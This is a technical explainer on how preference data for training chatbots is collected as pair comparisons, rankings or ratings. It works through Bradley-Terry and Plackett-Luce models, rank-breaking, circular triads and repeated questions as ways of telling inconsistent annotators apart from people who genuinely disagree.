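# What ranking many candidate responses reveals about annotator disagreement and value pluralism

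## What do annotators provide when they judge several responses?

In preference annotation, people called annotators judge which of several AI responses is better. Companies train chatbots on these judgements, and researchers use them to compare models or to study what different people want from an AI. The responses an annotator sees together, all to the same prompt, make up a candidate set. Usually the set holds two responses and the annotator picks the better one, which is called a pair comparison. Some projects show three or more and ask the annotator to rank them from best to worst, pick a favourite, or score each one.

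The longer formats take more reading, but they yield several judgements from one person about one prompt. These judgements seem useful for studying how and why people disagree, though how useful they are depends first on what each format records and omits.

### Why developers want the judgements

People can usually tell which of two answers to an open question is better, even though nobody can write down a formula that separates good answers from poor ones. They also find comparing answers much easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training method of the same name (RLHF), which builds on this ability and became widely known through ChatGPT. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare its responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their comparisons.

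A reward model is a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single number. It is trained on pairs of responses in which an annotator chose one and rejected the other, until the chosen response tends to get the higher number. The chatbot then writes new responses, often over thousands or millions of batches. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The annotators don't judge these new responses, so their preferences influence the chatbot only through the reward model's scores.

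Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many teams now use AI models for some or all of the judging. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is not public.

### Four formats

In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith (F), others a secular reply about how healing takes time (S). We can use this example to compare the formats, adding a neutral reply (N) that only offers condolences and asks what would help.

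An annotator who picks F over S tells us only that she preferred F to S on this occasion. We don't learn where she would rank N or whether she thinks F is good, since she may have picked the less bad of two poor responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how pools of annotators differ, describes a real dataset of such comparisons called MultiPref. It has 10,461 pairs of responses from six models, each judged on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Such a scale can record a tie or a strong preference as well as a winner, but developers often discard this extra information. Lambert reports that in early work at Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, but the reward model was trained only on which response won.

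The best-known use of full rankings is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pair comparisons, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. But all those pairs come from one person's reading of one set, and they are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. The team solved this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one item in a training batch, which also saved computation because the model had to process each response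 only once.

A ranking records the order of an annotator's preferences but not their strength. An annotator who strongly prefers F and only slightly prefers S to N submits the same ranking, F, S, N, as one who sees equal gaps between the three responses. A ranking also can't represent circular preferences. An annotator who would choose F over S, S over N and N over F when comparing one pair at a time has to contradict at least one of those choices to produce a ranking.

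Annotators provided less information for Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected. The 3,603 annotators, from five countries, each picked a favourite from four responses. Suppose the fourth reply to the grieving user is H, a list of helplines, and the annotator picks F. We then know that F beats S, N and H, but not how the annotator would order those three, so six different rankings fit the one choice. Two annotators who both pick F give the same answer, even if one would put S second and the other would put it last. Other features of the dataset partly make up for this. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, the median annotator made 67 choices, and annotators wrote down a reason for 44% of the choices.

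Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, received up to four responses from different models, and placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. One argument for this design is that researchers can convert ratings into a ranking but cannot recover ratings from a ranking. Another is that a slider captures how strongly people feel. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is also more demanding, which makes a person's scores noisier, and that scores are harder to compare between people. If one annotator gives response F a 90 and another gives it a 70, the second may like it less or may just give high marks less often. Ratings can record ties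 but, like rankings, cannot record a cycle, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

PRISM also contains no direct case of two people disagreeing about one reply. Each conversation belonged to one participant, so no two people rated the same item, as *Whose Gold?* notes.

In every format, annotators can judge only the responses in the candidate set. If a model writes three secular replies and a neutral one, a devout annotator's ranking can't show that she would have preferred a religious reply. This is why Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write deliberately varied responses for their dataset.

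It also matters whether a dataset records who made each judgement. Two or more judgements known to come from one person are same-annotator comparisons. A ranking always supplies some, because one person wrote it. Pair comparisons supply them only if the person judged several pairs and the dataset has an identifier for each annotator. Some published datasets have no identifiers. HelpSteer2, for instance, gives combined scores for each response without annotator identifiers.

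### From judgements to scores

To get scores out of choices, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive score, and if A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

With a score of 0.6 for F and 0.3 for S, F wins 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of their comparisons. Reward models output numbers that can be negative, so in practice a is the exponential of the model's output r(A), and the formula becomes

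P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 when an annotator picks F and 1.10 when an annotator picks S, so less probable choices add more to the loss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking, which keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four.

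The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, explain it with balls in a bag, one for each response. Someone draws a ball, and each ball's chance of coming out is its score divided by the total score of the balls still in the bag. The first ball drawn is the best response, the next is the second best, and so on until the bag is empty. For three responses:

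P(A over B over C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

Longer rankings add one more factor of the same kind for each response. Let F, S and N have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. F comes out first with probability 0.6. That leaves S and N, with 0.4 between them, so S comes next with probability 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and N is last. The ranking F, S, N therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. The same three scores fix the chances of the other five orders:

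| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, S, N | 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 | 0.450 |
| F, N, S | 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 | 0.150 |
| S, F, N | 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 | 0.257 |
| S, N, F | 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 | 0.043 |
| N, F, S | 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 | 0.067 |
| N, S, F | 0.1 × 0.3/0.9 | 0.033 |

F stands above S in three of these rows, and their probabilities add up to two thirds, the same figure that Bradley-Terry gives for the pair. A developer can train a reward model on the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking, as the makers of the Starling models did, or split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. (Whether people rank in the way the balls suggest is a separate matter.)

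Either way, a single set of scores covers everybody. If an annotator ranks N first and F last, the model treats her ranking as an unlikely draw from those scores, expected about 3% of the time. It cannot represent her as wanting something different. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF methods assume one true reward function lies behind all the judgements and treat departures from it as noise.

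### Four things that look like disagreement

The disagreement called "noise" is considerable. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Suppose a dataset without annotator names contains three comparisons of replies to the grieving user: F over S, S over N, and N over F. No single ranking fits all three, but there are at least four possible explanations for them.

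The least interesting explanation is that one annotator made all three comparisons, would rank the replies F, S, N, and clicked the wrong one in the last comparison. Unstable answers can have the same effect even when the annotator isn't rushing. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research, above all Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. People answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. Many of them apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that telling a clearly good reply from a clearly bad one is easier than answering such questions, but they count judgements about emotional support among the harder cases.

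The annotator may instead mean all three answers and would repeat them next week. Her preferences are then intransitive, meaning they run in a circle. A simple rule can produce this. Suppose F is the warmest and longest reply, N is the coolest and shortest, and she picks the warmer of two replies unless it is much longer. F beats S and S beats N on warmth, but N beats F on length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, lists the common sources of such circles as near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and groups of annotators whose preferences conflict. Conflicting groups can produce a circle in the combined data even when each annotator's own preferences are transitive.

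In the third story, three people made one comparison each. The first ranks the replies F, S, N, the second S, N, F, and the third N, F, S. All three answered sincerely and would answer the same way again, and the circle appears only when somebody pools their answers. The majority preferences in this group also form a circle, with two of the three people behind each step. When most writers talk about diverse values, they mean lasting differences between people, although such differences can have other causes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the two are answering different questions.

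The fourth story again has one annotator, but her own values conflict. She is devout and finds F the most comforting reply, but she also thinks a chatbot shouldn't assume a stranger's religion. She picks F over S, and S over N, because she finds them more comforting. But when she compares F with the plain N, the presumption in F stands out, and she picks N. Tomorrow she might pick F, because she has no fixed way to weigh comfort against presumption. Philosophers call the existence of several values that do not reduce to one value pluralism, and it applies within a person as well as between people. The four stories overlap here, because a conflict of values can make someone's answers waver or form a cycle.

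The ambiguity arises even with two responses. Suppose many anonymous annotators each compare F with S once, have to choose, and split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this split could come from a population in which everyone's choice varies at random from one occasion to the next, from two lasting camps of equal size, or from a population in which nobody prefers either response and everyone picks one only because they have to. More annotators of the same kind would not help, since all three populations produce exactly the same data.

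Asking annotators to rank F, S and N would help identify only one of the four stories. The three people with different preferences would give three different rankings, which would show their disagreement. The annotator who slips, the one who minds length and the one torn between comfort and presumption would each give a single ranking, and nobody could tell from it which of them had given it.

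## What does a ranking record that separate pair comparisons lose?

Suppose each annotator compares just one pair of the replies to the grieving user, and the dataset doesn't record who made which comparison. A researcher can then compute only pair counts, which give the share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. Rankings allow a fuller summary called a profile, which gives the share of annotators who hold each possible ranking. We can compute the pair counts from a profile by adding up the shares for rankings that put F above S, then those that put F above N, and so on. We usually can't recover the profile from the pair counts, because many different profiles produce the same counts.

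### How much each kind of data can hold

There are six ways to rank three responses. The six shares in a profile must add up to 100%, so five of them are free to vary and the sixth follows. Three responses form only three pairs, and each pair needs one number, because everyone who doesn't prefer F to S prefers S to F (leaving ties aside). The gap widens quickly with more responses:

| Responses | Possible rankings | Free numbers in the profile | Free numbers in the pair counts |
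| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 119 | 10 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 362,879 | 36 |

For the longest rankings in InstructGPT's training data, most of this advantage is theoretical, because nobody could recruit enough annotators to estimate 362,879 shares. For three or four responses, a few hundred annotators would give at least a rough estimate of the profile.

Four responses form six pairs, so an annotator who compares each pair separately can give 2⁶, or 64, patterns of answers. Only 24 of these fit a ranking. The other 40 all contain a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking of four therefore carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, while six unrelated answers could carry 6 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The gap is much larger with nine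 responses, where a ranking implies 36 pair comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits.

The six pairs in a ranking of four responses are not independent observations. If an annotator ranks F above S, S above N, and N above H, the other three comparisons follow. Treating all six as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose the four responses are equally good and people rank them at random. The number of other responses that F beats is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which has a variance of 1.25. Three independent comparisons would have a variance of 0.75. The true margin of error for F's average number of wins is therefore about 29% wider than a calculation based on independent pairs would suggest.

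### Two populations with the same pair counts

Here are two populations of 100 annotators who have ranked the religious reply (F), the secular reply (S) and the neutral reply (N):

| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, N, S | 40 | 5 |
| N, F, S | 0 | 35 |
| N, S, F | 25 | 25 |
| S, N, F | 35 | 0 |
| S, F, N | 0 | 35 |

In both populations, 60 people prefer N to F, 65 prefer N to S, and 60 prefer S to F, so collecting more anonymous comparisons would never distinguish the populations. But N is the favourite of 25 people in population 1 and 60 in population 2.

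The neutral reply is a compromise in population 1. Nobody ranks it last, but three quarters of the people would rather have something else, and 40 of them want the religious reply. In population 2 a majority like the neutral reply best, 35 people like it least, and only 5 want the religious one most. A company deciding whether its chatbot should ever offer a religious reply would want to know which population it was dealing with. (It matters for picking a single winner too, since some aggregation rules look at first places and others only at pairs.)

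The two populations have the same pair counts because opposite rankings cancel out. Someone who ranks F, N, S and someone who ranks S, N, F disagree about every pair, so together they add one vote to each side of every comparison. The same is true of someone who ranks N, F, S and someone who ranks S, F, N. Replacing 35 couples of the first kind with 35 of the second turns population 1 into population 2, which changes the favourites but not the pair counts.

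Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a smaller example of the same effect to prove that no method working from pair counts alone can give each response a probability equal to its share of first places. They also show that pair counts limit how many first places each response can have. Anyone whose favourite is F must prefer F to both S and N, so F can't have more first places than it has supporters in its weakest comparison. In our example, that allows at most 40 first places for F, 35 for S and 60 for N. Since F and S can have at most 75 between them, N must have at least 25. N's possible range is therefore 25 to 60, and Populations 1 and 2 are at the two ends of it.

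Rankings have a similar limit when the candidate set leaves something out. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that to find the response with the most first places, it is not enough to know how people would rank every smaller set. Their construction for four responses fits into two groups of eight people:

| Number of people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
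| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| 1 | A, B, D, C | B, A, D, C |
| 2 | C, B, A, D | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, B, A, C | D, A, B, C |
| 1 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 1 | D, C, A, B | D, C, B, A |

If we remove any one response, both groups contain the same rankings of the remaining three, in the same numbers. Yet two people in group 1 and nobody in group 2 rank A first, and the reverse is true for B. According to Halpern and colleagues, a method that uses only rankings of smaller sets can, in the worst case, do no better at finding the response with the most first places than picking one at random. Other summaries need much less information. The Borda count, for example, gives a response one point for each response ranked below it, and it needs only the pair counts.

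### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rank-breaking is the statistical term for splitting rankings into pairs. Researchers do it because many statistical methods accept only pair comparisons. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, introduced it as a faster way to estimate the scores in the Plackett-Luce model. Partial rankings can also be split. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes how a favourite chosen from three responses becomes two pairs, with the favourite winning both. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of pairs when an annotator orders the top m of k responses as m(2k − m − 1)/2. For example, an ordered top two from four responses yields five pairs.

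Which pairs the researcher keeps can bias the estimates. We can see this with the scores from the earlier Plackett-Luce example, 0.6 for F, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for N. The table shows how often the first response in each pair would win if a researcher had unlimited rankings from that model and split them in different ways:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | F over S | F over N | S over N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
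| True probability | 67% | 86% | 75% |
| All pairs | 67% | 86% | 75% |
| The favourite against each of the others | 67% | 86% | 75% |
| Only neighbours in the ranking | 64% | 79% | 73% |
| Each of the others against the last | 74% | 90% | 77% |

Keeping only neighbouring pairs discards comparisons unevenly, even though the other pairs follow from them. F and N are not neighbours when S comes between them, which happens far more often in the order F, S, N than in N, S, F (45% against 3%). Dropping the comparison of F and N from those rankings removes mostly wins for F. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, however many rankings there are, this method gives wrong scores unless all the true scores are equal.

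A dataset that records only each annotator's least favourite response has the opposite problem. N comes last about nine times as often as F, although F's score is only six times N's, so the pairs exaggerate the difference. Recording favourites avoids this, because in the model only the chance of coming first is proportional to the score.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairs are safe to take from partial rankings. The researcher looks for a response whose position relative to every other response is known and that has at least one response below it. She keeps the comparisons between that response and everything below it, weights them equally, and discards the rest. In one of their examples, a partial ranking of six items contains 13 pairs, and this method keeps only 6. Computing the exact probability of the partial ranking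 instead can be very slow. If annotators report only which response they put ninth, the calculation has to include 40,320 possible orders of the eight above it. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, study the same question for a wider family of ranking models.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used every pair from every full ranking. This would not bias the scores if the Plackett-Luce model were true, but the pairs still wouldn't be independent. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which tests whether two populations have the same preferences, gets independent pairs by taking only pairs that share no response. From a ranking of F, S, N and H, it uses only two of the six pairs, F with S and N with H.

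All these guarantees assume that one set of scores produced everybody's rankings. That assumption fails in population 1, where two ways of splitting rankings into pairs disagree even though both are safe under the model. F scores highest when each ranking's favourite is paired with the rest, but N scores highest when all pairs are used. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found a milder disagreement in real data from 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi. The scores from all pairs did not converge to the same values as the scores from whole rankings, probably because the Plackett-Luce model fits people's taste in sushi poorly.

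### Keeping track of who said what

Rankings differ from anonymous pairs in format and in containing several comparisons by the same annotator. Anonymous pairs lose information mostly because they lack these same-annotator comparisons, which a dataset can include without asking anyone for a ranking.

Suppose we ask each member of the two populations to compare N with F and then N with S, and keep the two answers together:

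| Answers from one person | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N over F, N over S | 25 | 60 |
| N over F, S over N | 35 | 0 |
| F over N, N over S | 40 | 5 |
| F over N, S over N | 0 | 35 |

The two populations now look completely different. If we count each comparison separately, though, both again have 60 people who prefer N to F and 65 who prefer N to S.

Two answers per person are enough to recover the profile of three responses, provided that everyone is transitive and answers without mistakes. Someone who prefers S to N and N to F must have the ranking S, N, F, so we can use the two questions about N to count the people who hold each of the two rankings with N in the middle. We can count the other four rankings by asking other people from the same population the two questions about F, and a third set of people the two about S. With four responses, two answers per person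 may not be enough. They can't separate the two groups of eight above, whichever two pairs we choose. Three answers can, because if everyone compares A with B, C and D, two people in group 1 prefer A every time and nobody in group 2 does.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if people's preferences depend in a simple way on the features of responses, two comparisons per person reveal how preferences vary across a population, while one reveals only the average. They also note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. Many existing datasets have therefore lost the information about how preferences vary, even if the same people answered hundreds of questions.

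One person's separate comparisons can also form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which a ranking does not allow. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) collected human comparisons to check AI judges against people. For each of 20 prompts, the researchers placed six answers in a circle and had annotators compare each answer with its two neighbours, which covered 6 of the 15 possible pairs. An annotator could therefore have given circular preferences, choosing each answer over the next all the way round. The study kept 600 judgements from five annotators and scored the AI judges against them one at a time, so the score did not reflect how one person's judgements fitted together.

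### Studies that turn rankings back into pairs

Several recent studies collected rankings but reported agreement on pairs. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read three long research reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers converted the medals for 200 questions into 600 pair judgements, each made by two experts. The experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs when a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient treatment of ties.

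We can't tell from either percentage whether the experts agreed about the best report. Suppose one expert ranks three reports A, B, C. A colleague who ranks them A, C, B agrees with her on two of the three pairs, and so does one who ranks them B, A, C. But only the first colleague shares her favourite, which is probably the most important difference between the two colleagues' rankings for someone choosing which system to use.

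In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each ranked four AI-written research proposals on each of ten topics. They ranked the proposals separately for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, which gives 50 rankings per person. Ma and colleagues split these rankings into pairs to measure agreement and to calculate Elo ratings, which are scores based on wins and losses. The two people agreed exactly on 44% of the pairs. On another 46%, one saw a tie where the other had a preference, and on the remaining 10% they preferred opposite proposals. This breakdown is more informative than a single agreement rate, but it doesn't show whether the opposite preferences were scattered across the rankings or came from a few that the two people ordered in nearly opposite ways.

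Very different patterns of disagreement can produce about the same rate of agreement on pairs, and only the original rankings can show which pattern occurred. For *EvoRS* (2026), a study of reward systems for training chatbots, three AI models ranked the four responses in each of 480 candidate sets, and people ranked 20 of the sets as a check. The AI models agreed with each other on 84% of the pairs, or about five out of six. Two models that differed slightly on every set, by swapping one pair of neighbouring responses, would score about the same. So would a panel that gave identical rankings for three quarters of the sets, but had one member that ranked responses in the opposite order to the others on the remaining quarter, which shared a particular kind of prompt.

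## How can an inconsistent annotator be told apart from annotators who disagree?

A ranking can't contain a circle, so it can't reveal one person's circular preferences. To find them, a researcher has to show one annotator every pair of responses separately and keep that annotator's answers together. The researcher also has to repeat some of the questions to check whether the answers are stable.

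### Counting circles

There are eight ways to answer the three comparisons among F, S and N. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are circular, one in each direction. Statisticians call three responses judged in a circle a circular triad. So an annotator who tosses a coin for every comparison will make about one triad in four circular.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads in larger sets without checking each one. It uses only the number of comparisons that each response wins. With n responses, the number of circular triads is

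d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × (sum of the squared win counts)

This works because in a triad without a circle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of responses it beats. Adding these up over all responses gives the number of triads without circles, and subtracting that from the total number of triads, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, gives the number of circular ones. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the count as this subtraction, which simplifies to the 1940 formula.

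Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, 1 − d/m, where d is the number of circular triads in an annotator's judgments and m is the largest number possible. With n responses, m is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. An annotator with no circular triads scores 1, and one with the maximum number scores 0.

With four responses, the first term of the formula is 7 and m is 2. Suppose an annotator's real order is F, S, N, H, where H is the list of helplines, and she gets at most one of the six comparisons wrong:

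| Her answers | Wins for F, S, N, H | Sum of squares | Circular triads | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 14 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 1 |
| S beats F by mistake | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 14 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 1 |
| N beats F by mistake | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 0.5 |
| H beats F by mistake | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 0 |

A single wrong answer can leave the coefficient at 1 or lower it to 0. People presumably slip most often when two responses are nearly as good as each other, and such responses are usually neighbours in the person's order. Swapping two neighbours produces a different ranking with no circle in it, so the count misses these mistakes. It rises most when the two responses are far apart in the order, where mistakes are presumably rarest.

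The coefficient is also easy to misread. A score of 0.5 sounds middling, but with four responses it is the average score of someone tossing a coin:

| Responses | Comparisons | Coin-tosser's average coefficient | Chance that a coin-tosser shows no circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.375 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.375 | 0.2% |

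So one set of four responses gives almost no evidence of whether an annotator is paying attention. A researcher needs either a larger set, which means many more comparisons, or several small sets from the same person. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the annotator doesn't have to answer every pair, because the share of circles among the triads she did complete is an unbiased estimate of the share among all of them. But if she answers a random half of the pairs, she completes only about an eighth of the triads.

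### How often people choose in circles

Few preference datasets can show how often annotators do this. Anonymous comparisons and rankings can't. Even a study that keeps track of its annotators may never have them compare all three pairs in a triad. The ring of comparisons in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, for instance, leaves out at least one pair from any three answers.

A larger dataset doesn't help either. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) pooled public sources to collect 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but reported circles only for AI judges. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2024 or 2025. The largest human source could not have contained a circle, because its preferences were inferred from Reddit and Stack Exchange scores. A comment counted as better than an earlier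 one if it had a higher score, and scores always put comments in a consistent order. Each score also combines the votes of many people, so the preferences aren't those of any one person.

The best evidence about people comes from psychologists who study gambling. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries that can't be ranked by which is more likely to pay more. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations, and so does B against C, and C against A. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. For some of their lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that this kind of circle was the most common pattern of choices.

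People can also report circular preferences by mistake, and Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that older tests of transitivity don't properly separate these mistakes from true circular preferences. The tests can go wrong when participants have different true preferences, because a group of transitive people can have circular majorities. The true and error model assumes that each person has a true preference in every pair but sometimes reports the opposite. Asking the same questions in two rounds shows how often people make this error.

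If 10% of answers are mistakes, an annotator who truly ranks the replies F, S, N gives circular answers in 9% of rounds, but gives the same circle in both rounds less than 1% of the time. An annotator whose true preferences are circular gives that circle in both rounds 53% of the time. A repeated circle is therefore much better evidence of circular preferences than a circle that appears once.

Birnbaum applied the model to the lottery data, which covered 100 people and 11 sets of three lotteries, and still found real circles. An estimated 11% of the preference patterns were circles in the direction that Butler and Pogrebna had predicted, and 18% were circles in the opposite direction. These lotteries were designed to cause circles, though, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often an annotator would have circular preferences among four chatbot replies. I would guess much less often,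 but that guess is too uncertain to use in training a model.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes routinely checking annotators for circles, because the check takes only one session and nobody has to answer the same question twice. The check is weak when annotators have to pick a winner, since random answers pass it three quarters of the time. If annotators can also report ties, and a random annotator picks ties as often as either response, only 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive, or 48%. Amidei corrects for chance by dividing an annotator's improvement over the chance rate by the largest improvement possible. An annotator who is transitive in 90% of triads scores (0.90 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or 0.81, if ties are allowed, but only 0.60 if they aren't.

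Amidei also concedes that a circle may not be a mistake if the instructions are vague. An annotator may judge two sentences by their grammar and the next two by their fluency, and produce a circle even though she applied each standard correctly. The check therefore works better for narrow questions than for broad ones such as "Which reply is better overall?", which is roughly what chatbot developers ask.

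### Asking the same question twice

An annotator can avoid circles completely and still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge who makes up a random ranking each session and answers every comparison in line with it. This judge never produces a circle but contradicts the previous session's answers about half the time. A judge with a fixed set of circular preferences gives the same answers every session, circles included. When Pokharel and colleagues had three AI models decide which homeless households and emergency patients should get help first, Llama's choices contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

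Repeated questions also distinguish an unstable annotator from a group of stable annotators who disagree. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what they add. Count a choice of F as +1 and a choice of S as −1. Each annotator then has a leaning, which is the average of the answers she would give if a researcher could ask her many times. It is 1 if she always picks F, −1 if she always picks S, and 0 if she picks each half the time. The model describes a population with three numbers:

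| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| μ | The average leaning |
| τ | Lasting disagreement, measured as the variance of leanings between annotators |
| α | Indecision, the share of answers that would be "neither" if the annotator could say so |

If undecided annotators toss a fair coin when they have to choose, the share of anonymous annotators who pick F is (1 + μ)/2. That share determines only μ. If 70% pick F, for example, μ is 0.4, but lasting disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and indecision from 0 to 0.6.

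Suppose some annotators answer the same question twice. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one annotator contradicts herself with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Momentary wavering raises both rates equally, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves τ/2, half the lasting disagreement.

We can apply this to the three populations that all produce an even split between F and S. If everyone wavers, an annotator is as likely to contradict herself as to contradict a stranger. With two firm camps, strangers disagree half the time, but nobody ever changes her answer. If nobody has a preference, repetition gives the same result as for people who waver. An option to abstain separates those two populations, because people with no preference will use it:

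| Population | Strangers disagree | One annotator contradicts herself | Lasting disagreement (τ) | Abstain when allowed (α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 100% |

Real populations will usually be mixtures. If half the annotators belong to two equal camps and the other half waver, two different annotators still disagree 50% of the time, but annotators contradict themselves only 25% of the time on average, which gives a τ of 0.5.

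The option to abstain matters even more if undecided annotators don't split evenly. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and all pick F because it is longer, while the 60% with a preference split evenly. F then gets 70% of the choices. Ties are common when annotators can report them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the differences between annotators' verdicts were cases where one person reported a tie and another picked a winner.

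Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They simulated 360 questions, each with 512 anonymous answers and up to 64 repeated answers and 64 with the option to abstain. For each question, they tried to decide whether a developer should treat the disagreement as noise, personalise the chatbot or ask for more information. They needed both repeats and abstentions to sort all three kinds of question reliably. Because the simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that people behave the same way. A high τ also doesn't prove that people hold different values, since they may consistently differ in how they read the instructions.

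The method also needs many repeats. If 100 annotators each answer one question twice, the standard error of τ, which ranges from 0 to 1, can be about 0.1. A project with only a few repeats per question can estimate lasting disagreement across the whole dataset but not for individual prompts.

### How stable people's answers are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to train and test their model. With so few repeated comparisons, however, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

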